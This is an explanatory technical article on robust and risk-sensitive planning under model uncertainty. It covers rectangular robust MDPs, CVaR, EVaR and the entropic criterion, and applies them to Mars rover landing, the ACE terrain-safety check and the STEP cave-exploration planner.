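The number of samples needed grows exponentially because a loss L can dominate the entropic criterion even when its probability is only about exp(−θL), and a learner needs about exp(θL) samples to see such a loss once. With costs of up to 1 per step, the largest possible discounted loss is 1/(1 − γ), which gives the exponent in the lower bound. No algorithm can avoid this growth in the hardest problems. The designer can reduce the number of samples needed by lowering θ, shortening the horizon, or putting rare accidents into the model directly instead of waiting for the simulator to produce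 them.

Many problems are much easier than the bounds suggest. The 1% accidents on Direct and Ridge show up within a few hundred simulated drives. But after 100,000 simulated drives on Detour, there is still a 90% chance that the learner has never seen the electrical fault, in which case its score for the route at θ = 0.05 would be far too low.

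## What if the probabilities themselves are uncertain?

Most of the criteria so far take the transition probabilities as given, but someone has to estimate them. Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains even when the model is exactly right. A designer who knows that Direct has a 1% accident risk still can't tell whether the next drive will end in an accident. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the model, such as not knowing whether the risk is 1% or 3%. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

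Data can leave a lot of epistemic uncertainty. If 300 test drives on Direct produce three accidents, the estimated risk is 1%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Suppose the designer combines such data with what engineers know about the ground and concludes that the risk lies between 0.5% and 3%.

| Route | Accident probability | Lowest possible mean | Highest possible mean |
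|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.5% to 3% | 15 | 40 |
| Ridge | 1% | 21 | 21 |
| Detour | none | 30 | 30 |

A robust planner picks the route whose highest possible mean is lowest, which is Ridge. It compares only means, so it gives no extra weight to the 1% chance that Ridge costs 120. If Ridge's risk were also uncertain over the same range, its highest possible mean would be 23 and the planner would still choose it. The planner would choose Direct only if the designer could bring the upper limit on Direct's risk below 1.1%, which would take about 38,000 test drives with an observed rate of 1%.

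Running a policy many times averages out luck but not an error in the model. If the true risk is 3%, a thousand drives on Direct will cost about 40,000, twice the cost expected from the 1% estimate. Rigter considers the robust objective natural for a policy that runs many times, because luck in any single run then matters little.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust MDP has a set 𝒫 of candidate transition probabilities where an ordinary MDP has only one. The planner solves

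$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\ E_{\pi,p}[C]$$

where π is the policy. The literature usually describes the maximum as the move of an opponent called nature.

This problem is hard for an arbitrary set 𝒫. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, lecture notes, November 2026) gives a proof that even evaluating the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. *Robust, Risk-Sensitive, and Data-driven Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Le Tallec, 2007) showed that the planning problem is NP-hard even if the uncertain parameters have only two possible values.

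The usual way out is to assume that the set is rectangular, meaning that nature chooses the probabilities in each state separately and its choice in one state never restricts its choice in another. If nature also chooses separately for each action, the recursion is

$$v(x) = \min_a\ \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(x,a)}\ \sum_y p(y)\,\big[\,c(x,a,y) + \gamma\, v(y)\,\big]$$

In the ball task with γ = 0.9, suppose the chance that a grasp works lies somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. Failure leads to a higher cost than success, so the worst case is 0.6. The discounted cost of grasping until it works then solves v = 1 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 1.9 + 0.4v), which gives 3.17. Lining up the gripper first has a discounted cost of 3.44, so the robust planner still grasps. It would line up first only if the lower limit fell below 0.474, where the two costs are equal.

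Value iteration converges as before, because taking the largest of several averages can't widen the gap between two guesses at the value function. Rectangularity also makes it easy to find the worst-case probabilities for a fixed policy. This problem is an ordinary MDP whose actions are the permitted probabilities, and the worst ones can be chosen separately in each state because the choice in one state doesn't restrict the choices in others.

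The rectangularity assumption is hard to weaken. Grand-Clément proves that, for a closed and convex set of candidate probabilities, a recursion over states gives the right answer for all costs, starting points and discount factors only if the set is rectangular. The notes use a version of rectangularity that allows links between the actions within a state, and with these links the best policy may have to randomise.

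### The price of rectangularity

Rectangular planning can be overcautious because it allows every estimate to be wrong in the worst direction at once. Suppose a drive has 20 legs, each with an estimated accident risk of 1%, a standard error of half a percentage point, and an upper limit of 2%, two standard errors above the estimate. The estimates imply 0.2 expected accidents per drive, but a rectangular planner prepares for 0.4 because it allows all 20 risks to be 2%. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the total plus two standard errors is about 0.245.

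A rectangular model can also make the planner choose a plan that is worse under every candidate model. Suppose a route has an ordinary cost of 10 and two legs, and an accident on either leg costs 1,000. Frozen ground makes the first leg riskier and the second safer, so the two risks always add up to 3.5%, with each between 0.5% and 3%. The expected cost is 45 whatever the ground is like. The rectangular model allows both risks to be 3% at once, which gives an expected cost of 70. The planner would then choose a safe route that always costs 60, although its expected cost is 15 higher under every possible ground condition.

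Enlarging the set of models can also make learning useless. In a case adapted from an example in Grand-Clément's notes, one of two passes is permanently blocked, and the rover has to cross every day without being told which. Trying the blocked pass costs 1. A rover with memory can toss a coin on the first day and take the open pass from then on, for an expected cost of 0.5. If the set also includes models in which the blocked pass changes at random from day to day, Nature can make each pass equally likely to be blocked every day, so the rover learns nothing useful from experience. With γ = 0.9, the best achievable expected cost rises to 5. The theorem that guarantees a stationary optimal policy when actions are linked requires this larger set, because it assumes that 𝒫 contains all mixtures of its members.

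Several remedies keep some of the tractability. Grand-Clément describes models that limit how many times nature may depart from the estimates. With a limit of three, the planner for the 20-leg drive prepares for 0.23 accidents instead of 0.4. The state then includes the number of departures so far, which the controller has to know. This is awkward for a rover, which can tell whether it had an accident but not how likely the accident was. Le Tallec instead lets nature choose unlikely models but penalizes it for doing so.

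A planner can instead minimise the largest regret, where regret is the gap between a plan's expected cost and that of the best plan for the true model. If Direct's risk lies between 0.5% and 1.2%, its expected cost lies between 15 and 22. The robust planner picks Ridge, whose expected cost is 21, to avoid the possible 22. But choosing Direct adds at most 1 to the expected cost, while choosing Ridge can add 6, so minimising the largest regret favours Direct. Direct seems the more sensible choice here, but Le Tallec found most versions of the regret problem intractable.

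### Risk aversion as altered probabilities

A planner who trusts the model but dislikes risk can behave exactly like one who cares only about means but distrusts the model. Every coherent risk measure is the highest expected cost over some set 𝒬 of altered probabilities:

$$\rho(C) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ E_q[C]$$

For CVaR, the set contains every distribution q that scales no outcome's probability up by more than 1/α:

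$$q(\omega) \le \frac{p(\omega)}{\alpha}\quad\text{for every outcome } \omega$$

With α = 1/3, nature can triple the accident risk on Direct from 1% to 3%, which raises the mean to 40. So a planner who is certain the risk is 1% and uses CVaR at α = 1/3 gives Direct the same score as a robust planner who allows for a risk of up to 3%. Ridge scores 23 and Detour 30, so both planners take Ridge.

The entropic criterion isn't coherent, and it has a penalty where CVaR has a fixed limit:

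$$\rho_\theta(C) = \max_q \Big\{ E_q[C] - \frac{1}{\theta} \sum_\omega q(\omega) \log\frac{q(\omega)}{p(\omega)} \Big\}$$

The sum is the relative entropy, which measures how far q departs from p and is zero when they are equal. Nature's best choice is to multiply each probability by exp(θC) and rescale the results so they add up to 1. For that q, log(q/p) equals θC − log E[exp(θC)], and substituting this into the braces leaves the familiar (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)].

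EVaR uses the same relative entropy but limits it to log(1/α) instead of penalizing it. The table shows how each criterion changes the 1% accident risk on Direct.

| Criterion | Altered accident risk | Mean at that risk | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Entropic, θ = 0.001 | 2.7% | 36.7 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| CVaR, α = 1/3 | 3% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 10% | 110 | 0 | 110 |
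| EVaR, α = 0.1 | 64% | 650 | 0 | 650 |
| Entropic, θ = 0.05 | almost 100% | 1,010 | 92 | 918 |
| Minimax | 100% | 1,010 | 0 | 1,010 |

This explains why the electrical fault affects the two criteria so differently. At θ = 0.05, the entropic planner acts as if the one-in-a-million fault on Detour were almost certain. The penalty for this is 276, so the score is 1,030 − 276 = 754. CVaR at α = 0.05 can raise the fault's probability to at most 20 in a million, which adds 0.02 to the score.

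It also suggests a way to choose θ. If 3% is the highest plausible risk on Direct, the matching θ is about 0.0011. A θ of 0.05 makes sense as an allowance for model error only if a risk estimated at 1% could be close to 100%. But θ can be matched to only one hazard at a time. At θ = 0.0011, the risk on Ridge rises only from 1% to 1.1%, because the exponential shifts probability mostly towards the largest losses.

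Minimax is the case where nature can choose any probabilities for the possible outcomes. The limit on scaling disappears as α shrinks to zero, and the penalty disappears as θ grows. Nature can then put all the weight on any outcome that has some chance of happening, so the highest expected cost is the worst possible cost. The same happens in the robust recursion if every 𝒫(x, a) contains all distributions over the possible next states. In the ball task, nature could then make every grasp fail, so the robust planner would line up the gripper first, as the minimax planner does.

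Baras and James (1997), in *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Output Feedback Control for Finite State Machines*, derived a similar game from control theory. They assumed that larger disturbances are exponentially less likely, then made disturbances ever rarer while raising θ in proportion. In the limit, the exponential criterion becomes a game in which an opponent chooses the disturbances and is penalized λ per unit of their size. If the system starts at rest and the controller can hold the opponent's net gain to zero, the total cost of a run is at most λ times the total size of the disturbances. Small errors in the model then cause only small costs, which a plain worst-case bound doesn't guarantee.

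### When the equivalence survives many steps

A nested criterion, which applies a coherent risk measure afresh at every step, gives the same recursion as a rectangular robust MDP. For nested CVaR, each set 𝒫(x, a) contains the distributions that raise no transition probability by more than a factor of 1/α. Le Tallec similarly proved that worst-case planning with a rectangular set and a penalty for unlikely models is equivalent to minimising a dynamically consistent convex risk measure whose assessment depends only on the current state.

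Static CVaR also corresponds to a robust problem, but its uncertainty set isn't rectangular. The limit of 1/α applies to the whole run, so the product of the scaling factors at each step can't exceed 1/α. The two-stage version of Direct has a 10% chance of a warning and then a 10% chance of an accident after a warning. At α = 0.1, nature can make either the warning certain or an accident certain after a warning, but not both, so the accident risk rises from 1% to 10%. Nested CVaR allows a factor of 10 at each step, which makes the accident certain, so it is overcautious for the same reason as rectangular robust planning.

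Because the steps share one limit, what nature may do in a state depends on what it has done before. Grand-Clément points out that the resulting probabilities depend on the history and that the set of allowed probabilities generally depends on the policy too. This differs greatly from a rover facing an unknown but constant accident risk. Static EVaR has the same difficulty, since the whole run shares one allowance of relative entropy.

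The entropic criterion without discounting avoids the problem. The relative entropy of a whole run is the expected sum of the relative entropies of its steps, so the penalty on nature can be applied step by step, and the static and nested forms agree.

### Treating the model as random

A designer may know how likely each value in a range is, as well as the range itself. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, treat the transition probabilities as random and apply a risk measure to the expected cost, which varies from model to model. Suppose Direct's risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, so its expected cost is 15 or 25. A planner who averages over the models gets 20 and still takes Direct. CVaR at α = 0.5 over the models counts only the worse one, which gives 25 for Direct and 21 for Ridge. A planner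 who uses it is averse to uncertainty about which model is right but risk-neutral about the outcomes within each model. If the risk is instead known to be 1%, CVaR at α = 0.5 over the outcomes gives 30 for Direct and 22 for Ridge.

Benyamine and colleagues proved in February 2026 that almost no such measure works inside a Bellman recursion. They considered measures that depend only on the distribution and never rank a worse result above a better one. If the model is unknown but fixed, only the worst case and the best case have a valid recursion over states. If a new model is drawn at every step, the mean has one too. These limits hold even when the unknown probabilities in different states are independent.

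Using the mean probabilities gives the wrong expected cost for a fixed model because the state leaves out what the controller has learnt. Suppose each attempt at a manoeuvre costs 1 and fails with an unknown probability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, the expected cost is 2.56 if that probability stays the same and 1.82 if it changes at random before every attempt. The recursion returns 1.82, which underestimates the cost for the fixed model because every failure is evidence that the next attempt will probably fail as well.

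Other measures fail for algebraic reasons. The value of a later state is multiplied by γ and a transition probability when it contributes to the value of an earlier one, so halving every cost has to halve the score. This rules out the entropic criterion, although it has a recursion for chance within a known model. The contributions from two possible next states are also added, so the score of a sum of independent costs has to equal the sum of their scores, which rules out CVaR.

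To take a moderate attitude to model error, a designer therefore has to give the controller more memory, nest the risk measure, or search for a good policy without a recursion. This result helps explain why robust MDPs are still the standard approach despite their pessimism. Optimising a percentile of the expected cost over fixed models is NP-hard, and Benyamine and colleagues say it is unknown how hard the CVaR and entropic versions are.

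### Hazards that the model omits

CVaR, EVaR and the entropic criterion can only scale the model's probabilities, so an outcome that the model gives zero probability stays at zero. If the model leaves out the electrical fault, Detour scores 30 at every α and every θ.

An explicit uncertainty set is more flexible. The designer can allow any fault probability from zero to 0.1%, which makes Detour's highest mean 31. Grand-Clément mentions sets that let every transition probability differ from its estimate by up to some ε, which covers transitions nobody has observed. But such a set also allows physically impossible jumps, and it only covers states already in the model, so somebody must first have thought of the fault and given it a state and a cost.

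Altering the probabilities also does not correct a wrong cost. Suppose trouble on Ridge really costs 1,000 instead of the assumed 100. The true mean is then 30, but a planner who triples the accident risk as a precaution expects only 23. The planner would have to assume a 10% risk to make up for the error.

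## How do planetary rovers weigh progress against loss?

Planetary rovers are the standard example of a controller that has to balance progress against loss. A radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover around a rock as it drives. In *Decision-Theoretic Control of Planetary Rovers*, Zilberstein, Washington and colleagues expected missions to communicate with Earth only once or twice a day. A collision can end a mission because nobody can repair the rover, but a rover that avoids all risk won't reach anything worth studying.

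Rover designers tend to use different criteria for time, landing and driving, because the worst outcome differs in each case.

### Time and energy

According to Zilberstein and colleagues, a traditional command plan uses worst-case estimates of time and energy. If the rover finishes an operation early, it waits until the scheduled start of the next one. If it runs late, it may have to abandon the operation. The rover rarely exceeds its limits, but it loses a lot of working time.

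They proposed maximising the expected science return, meaning the value of the data the rover collects. The problem is an MDP whose state includes the remaining time and energy, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of resources. To keep the problem small, they plan for one target at a time and charge for the resources it uses. Let V(r) be the expected science from all later targets if the rover reaches them with resources r. Using up Δr at the current target then has an opportunity cost of

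$$OC(r, \Delta r) = V(r) - V(r - \Delta r)$$

A rover that maximises the expected value of the current data minus this cost provably makes the same choices as one that plans for all targets together.

A rover that uses this rule can be risk-averse about time even though it is risk-neutral about science. Suppose the later targets are worth 12 points if 60 minutes remain, 11 if 50 remain, 9 if 40 remain and 6 if 30 remain. With 60 minutes left, a measurement that always takes 20 minutes lowers the value of the later targets by 3 points. A measurement that is equally likely to take 10 or 30 minutes lowers it by 3.5 points on average. The rover therefore chooses the predictable measurement if the data are equally good.

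Zilberstein and colleagues also tested a learning method on a simulated rover with five targets and 300 minutes. At each target, the rover could take pictures, use a spectrometer or move on. The method treated the targets as nearly separate problems. It did better than ordinary Q-learning at first but never reached the optimal policy. The team designed both methods for K9, a NASA prototype, not for a rover on Mars.

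Expected value is easy to defend here because the simulated rover could not be lost. Running out of time only ended the run, so the worst outcome was a day with little data.

### A limit on failed landings

Every landing carries some risk of losing the rover, so a rule that forbids all risk would rule out the mission. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) describes how operators decided whether to correct each spacecraft's course before it entered the atmosphere. They checked whether the probability of a safe landing was above a set threshold, which was 91% for the rover Spirit and 96% for Opportunity.

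Ono and colleagues wanted spacecraft to manage such limits themselves, so their planner minimises expected cost under a chance constraint. To make a Bellman recursion possible, it replaces the probability of failure with the expected number of failures. The expected number is never lower than the probability, but it can be higher because a run that enters forbidden states twice counts as two failures. The planner then searches for the penalty per failure that brings the expected number under the limit, much as Geibel and Wysotzki's method does. In 10,000 simulated runs of a path-planning problem, 8.05% of runs failed under a 10% limit and 0.81% under a 1% limit.

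They also simulated a Mars landing using real terrain data from East Margaritifer. The map covered 2 km by 2 km at a resolution of 1 m, which gave four million states at each stage. The spacecraft could correct its course three times, with a random error after each correction. The cost was the distance the rover would have to drive after landing to visit a set number of science targets.

| Permitted chance of failure | Chance under the chosen plan | Expected drive | Penalty per failure |
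|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 637.81 m | 725.2 m |
| 0.1% | 0.0160% | 644.82 m | 801.0 m |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.54 m | 910.5 m |

Making the limit a hundred times stricter lengthens the expected drive by less than 8 m, or 1.2%. Most of the change comes from moving the landing point from one science target to another with fewer obstacles around it. Because of this jump, no penalty gives a risk close to 0.1%, so the planner picks the next safer plan, which is much safer than the 0.1% limit requires.

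The penalties in the last column are in metres of driving, and they are very low. Even a designer who considered losing the rover no worse than driving an extra 1 km would choose a risk below 0.01%. A 1% limit would be hard to defend at this site, because it allows roughly a hundred times the risk to save a few metres of driving. The saving could be larger where the best science targets lie among the worst hazards.

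An earlier study had to combine several criteria because the designers knew much more about some errors than about others. Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram, in *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach*, compared landing systems for a proposed 2018 Mars rover. They had a probability distribution for the drift during entry and parachute descent. For the errors of two new landing technologies, they had only upper limits. Their planner therefore minimised

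$$E_{\text{drift}}\Big[\max_{\text{landing errors}} \text{driving distance}\Big]$$

with a 1% limit on the probability that the drift would leave the spacecraft where the worst landing errors could cause a failure. The average leaves out those cases.

One of the technologies lets the spacecraft divert by up to 300 m during its powered descent, with an error of up to 100 m. The other detects small hazards just before touchdown and moves the landing point by up to 2 m.

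| Landing system | Expected drive |
|---|---|
| Neither technology | 10,443 m |
| Hazard detection only | 9,145 m |
| Both | 8,657 m |
| Powered diversion only | No landing site meets the 1% limit |

Adding the powered diversion alone makes every landing site too dangerous. Kuwata and colleagues attribute this to the diversion's 100 m error, but the worst-case criterion probably contributes too. It rejects a landing point if a single dangerous rock lies anywhere within 100 m. Without the diversion, the planner treats the landing position as random, so the same rock counts only in proportion to the chance of hitting it. Using a probability distribution for the 100 m error might have made the diversion look much safer.

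Both studies tested their planners only in simulation.

### Worst-case bounds on the suspension

Mars rovers use a worst-case rule when they drive themselves. Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, checks possible paths with an algorithm called Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE). Otsu, Matheron and colleagues (2018), who describe the algorithm in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, accept that it will sometimes reject safe ground but consider it unacceptable for it to approve unsafe ground.

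The software on Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity, called GESTALT, treats the rover as a single point and enlarges every obstacle by the rover's radius. The rover therefore can't straddle a rock, even one that would pass easily under its belly. ACE considers each wheel separately:

1. For a given position and heading, it draws a box around all the places where each wheel could touch the ground.
2. It finds the lowest and highest ground in each box.
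3. It calculates the most extreme suspension angles, body tilt and belly height that those wheel heights allow.
4. It rejects the position if any of these worst cases breaks a safety limit.

Suppose two wheels are 1 m apart. The front wheel could be 0 to 20 cm above level ground, and the rear wheel 0 to 10 cm. The line between them can then tilt up by at most 11.5° and down by at most 5.7°. These extremes always occur when each wheel is at its highest or lowest point, so ACE has to check only eight combinations for the three wheels on one side. An exact calculation would have to search repeatedly for the position in which the rover settles, which is too slow for the rover's processor. ACE takes about 10 to 15 milliseconds per position.

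The bounds can be far too cautious when a large rock lies inside a wheel's box but the wheel misses it. In one simulated drive, ACE allowed for a pitch of about 10° when the true pitch was about 1°.

The best indication of how much passable ground ACE rejects comes from a simulation by Otsu and colleagues. They created 20 maps for each level of rock cover and sent a rover to a point 20 m away. They compared ACE with a version of GESTALT and with an ideal planner that knew exactly how the rover would settle. They measured extra distance relative to a straight line.

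| Rock cover | GESTALT version | ACE | Ideal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Arrives on 40% of maps, 33% extra distance | Arrives on at least 95%, almost no extra distance | Always arrives, almost no extra distance |
| 15% | Never arrives | Arrives on at least 95%, 12% extra distance | Always arrives, almost no extra distance |
| 20% | Never arrives | Arrives much less often, 33% extra distance | Always arrives, 3% extra distance |

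The ideal planner always found a safe path, so ACE's failures come from its caution. At Perseverance's landing site, rocks typically cover less than 15% of the ground, so the rover rarely has to drive where ACE performs badly.

The guarantee also depends on how accurate the rover's map of the ground is. In simulations with a perfect map, the rover's true position always stayed within the bounds. When a test rover drove 130 m on Earth, its position stayed within them in only 98.74% of measurements, because the stereo cameras misjudged some heights. Adding a margin of 15 mm to the heights raised this to 100%. However, the test was short, and a larger camera error elsewhere could still put the rover outside the bounds.

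Otsu and colleagues mention a probabilistic version of ACE, by Ghosh, Otsu and Ono, as a way to make it less conservative. A rover could then accept a position if the chance of breaking a safety limit were small enough, which would replace the worst-case rule with a chance constraint.

### What the driving record supports

Perseverance set the record for the longest distance driven on another world on 11 October 2026 (NASA, 2026). collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) gives the distance as 45.22 km. AutoNav, the rover's self-driving system, controlled more than 90% of that driving, compared with about 5% for the first AutoNav on Spirit and Opportunity. Perseverance has covered up to 412 m in a day. According to NASA, it crossed a boulder field about half a kilometre wide in roughly a third of the time other NASA Mars rovers would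 have taken.

This record is good evidence that a worst-case check can leave a rover enough freedom to make progress, but weaker evidence of safety. If every kilometre carried the same independent risk, about 40 km of self-driving without a loss would not rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate of one loss every 14 km. The case for ACE's safety therefore rests mainly on its geometry and on tests on Earth.

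*Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) describes navigation software that ranks candidate paths and then uses ACE only to check them. The rover looks for the best-ranked path that passes. This resembles the mixed criterion, but ACE limits the rover's posture at each point rather than the worst-case total cost, so the rover doesn't need to track past costs.

The ranking can therefore change without weakening the safety check. *MLNav* (Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2022) adds a neural network that helps to rank the paths. On terrain data from Perseverance, this cut collision checks to about a tenth. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL, 2021) reports that the success rate on complex terrain rose from 69.9% to 78.8%, with 1,500 simulated runs for each planner. These results come from simulation, not from drives on Mars. ACE still checks the paths, so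 a bad prediction can waste time but can't get an unsafe path approved.

A worst-case check protects only against the hazards it measures. Early in Curiosity's mission, small, sharp rocks began to puncture its wheels. According to the engineer Jennifer Trosper, quoted in The Robot Report, Curiosity's AutoNav didn't avoid those rocks, and the wheel damage kept the rover from using AutoNav. ACE's safety limits for Perseverance cover belly clearance, body tilt, suspension angles and how far a wheel might drop, but not rock sharpness or wheel slip in sand.

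People on Earth therefore also plan and check drives. Ono and colleagues write that operators plan paths through rocky ground in advance and allow for uncertainty about the rover's position. Otsu and colleagues write that ground teams simulate how a rover will settle on the terrain before they send driving commands. For Perseverance, engineers use visualisation software to plan a drive to a set destination, and AutoNav finds its own way around obstacles. JPL's *Perseverance AutoNav Avoids a Boulder* (2023) shows the rover using AutoNav to steer around a 35 cm rock in July 2023.

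NASA has also tried letting AI do some of the planning. Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* describes an animation of a drive in which the rover compares paths to a waypoint from moment to moment. This onboard check can therefore stay the same whether a person or an AI chooses the waypoints.

### Tail risk in caves and tunnels

Robots on Earth have tested a less strict approach. Fan, Otsu and colleagues (2021), in *STEP*, used CVaR to plan paths for robots exploring unknown ground. STEP divides the ground into small patches and estimates the cost of crossing each one, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. A patch that the sensors can't see well has a large σ. The system assumes that the uncertainty follows a bell curve, which gives

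$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mu + k_\alpha\,\sigma$$

where k is about 0.2 for α = 0.9, 0.8 for α = 0.5 and 1.8 for α = 0.1. (The paper counts α the other way round, so its most cautious setting, 0.95, is 0.05 here.)

Suppose the robot can cross a clearly visible patch with μ = 0.30 and σ = 0.05, or a poorly visible one with μ = 0.20 and σ = 0.20. At α = 0.9 their scores are 0.31 and 0.24, so the robot chooses the poorly visible patch. At α = 0.1 the scores are 0.39 and 0.55, so it chooses the clearly visible one. As the robot gets closer and sees more, σ shrinks and the poorly visible patch may become the better choice again.

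STEP adds up the CVaR of every patch on a path. This sum is a nested criterion and can exaggerate the risk. If a path has 20 equally uncertain patches with independent errors, the sum exceeds the expected cost by about 4.5 times as much as the CVaR of the total cost does. The exaggeration is smaller if the errors are related, for example because the robot has misjudged its own position. Assuming a bell curve can instead understate the risk when disasters are rare, as it can in Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic.

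STEP also has limits on risk and tilt. It treats any patch whose CVaR is above a set level as an obstacle and looks for a low-cost path through the rest. The planner can exceed the limits slightly, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. If every path leads to a collision, the robot brakes as hard as it can.

In 50 simulated runs, cautious settings led to long detours compared with the shorter paths from settings close to the mean. A wheeled robot then explored two levels of an abandoned subway, and a four-legged robot covered 420 m of a lava tube in 24 minutes, about seven times the driving speed of a Mars rover. These field runs show that CVaR planning can work in real time on rough ground, but they included no side-by-side comparison with planning by the mean, so they don't show whether it prevents more accidents.

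A longer paper, *STEP* (2023), covers the system's use in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots that explore underground. It explains that the system applies looser limits to distant ground, where small sensor errors would otherwise create false obstacles. Recognising a 10 cm step from 100 m away, for example, would require an orientation estimate accurate to within 0.06°. Loosening the limits is reasonable because the robot can check the ground again when it gets closer.

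In both papers, the planner also gradually raises the allowed risk when no path is acceptable at the current α, until it finds one. This makes sense if staying put is dangerous too, or if people can recover a damaged robot. But a Mars rover that finds no safe path can usually stop and wait for new instructions, though it may lose a day of driving.
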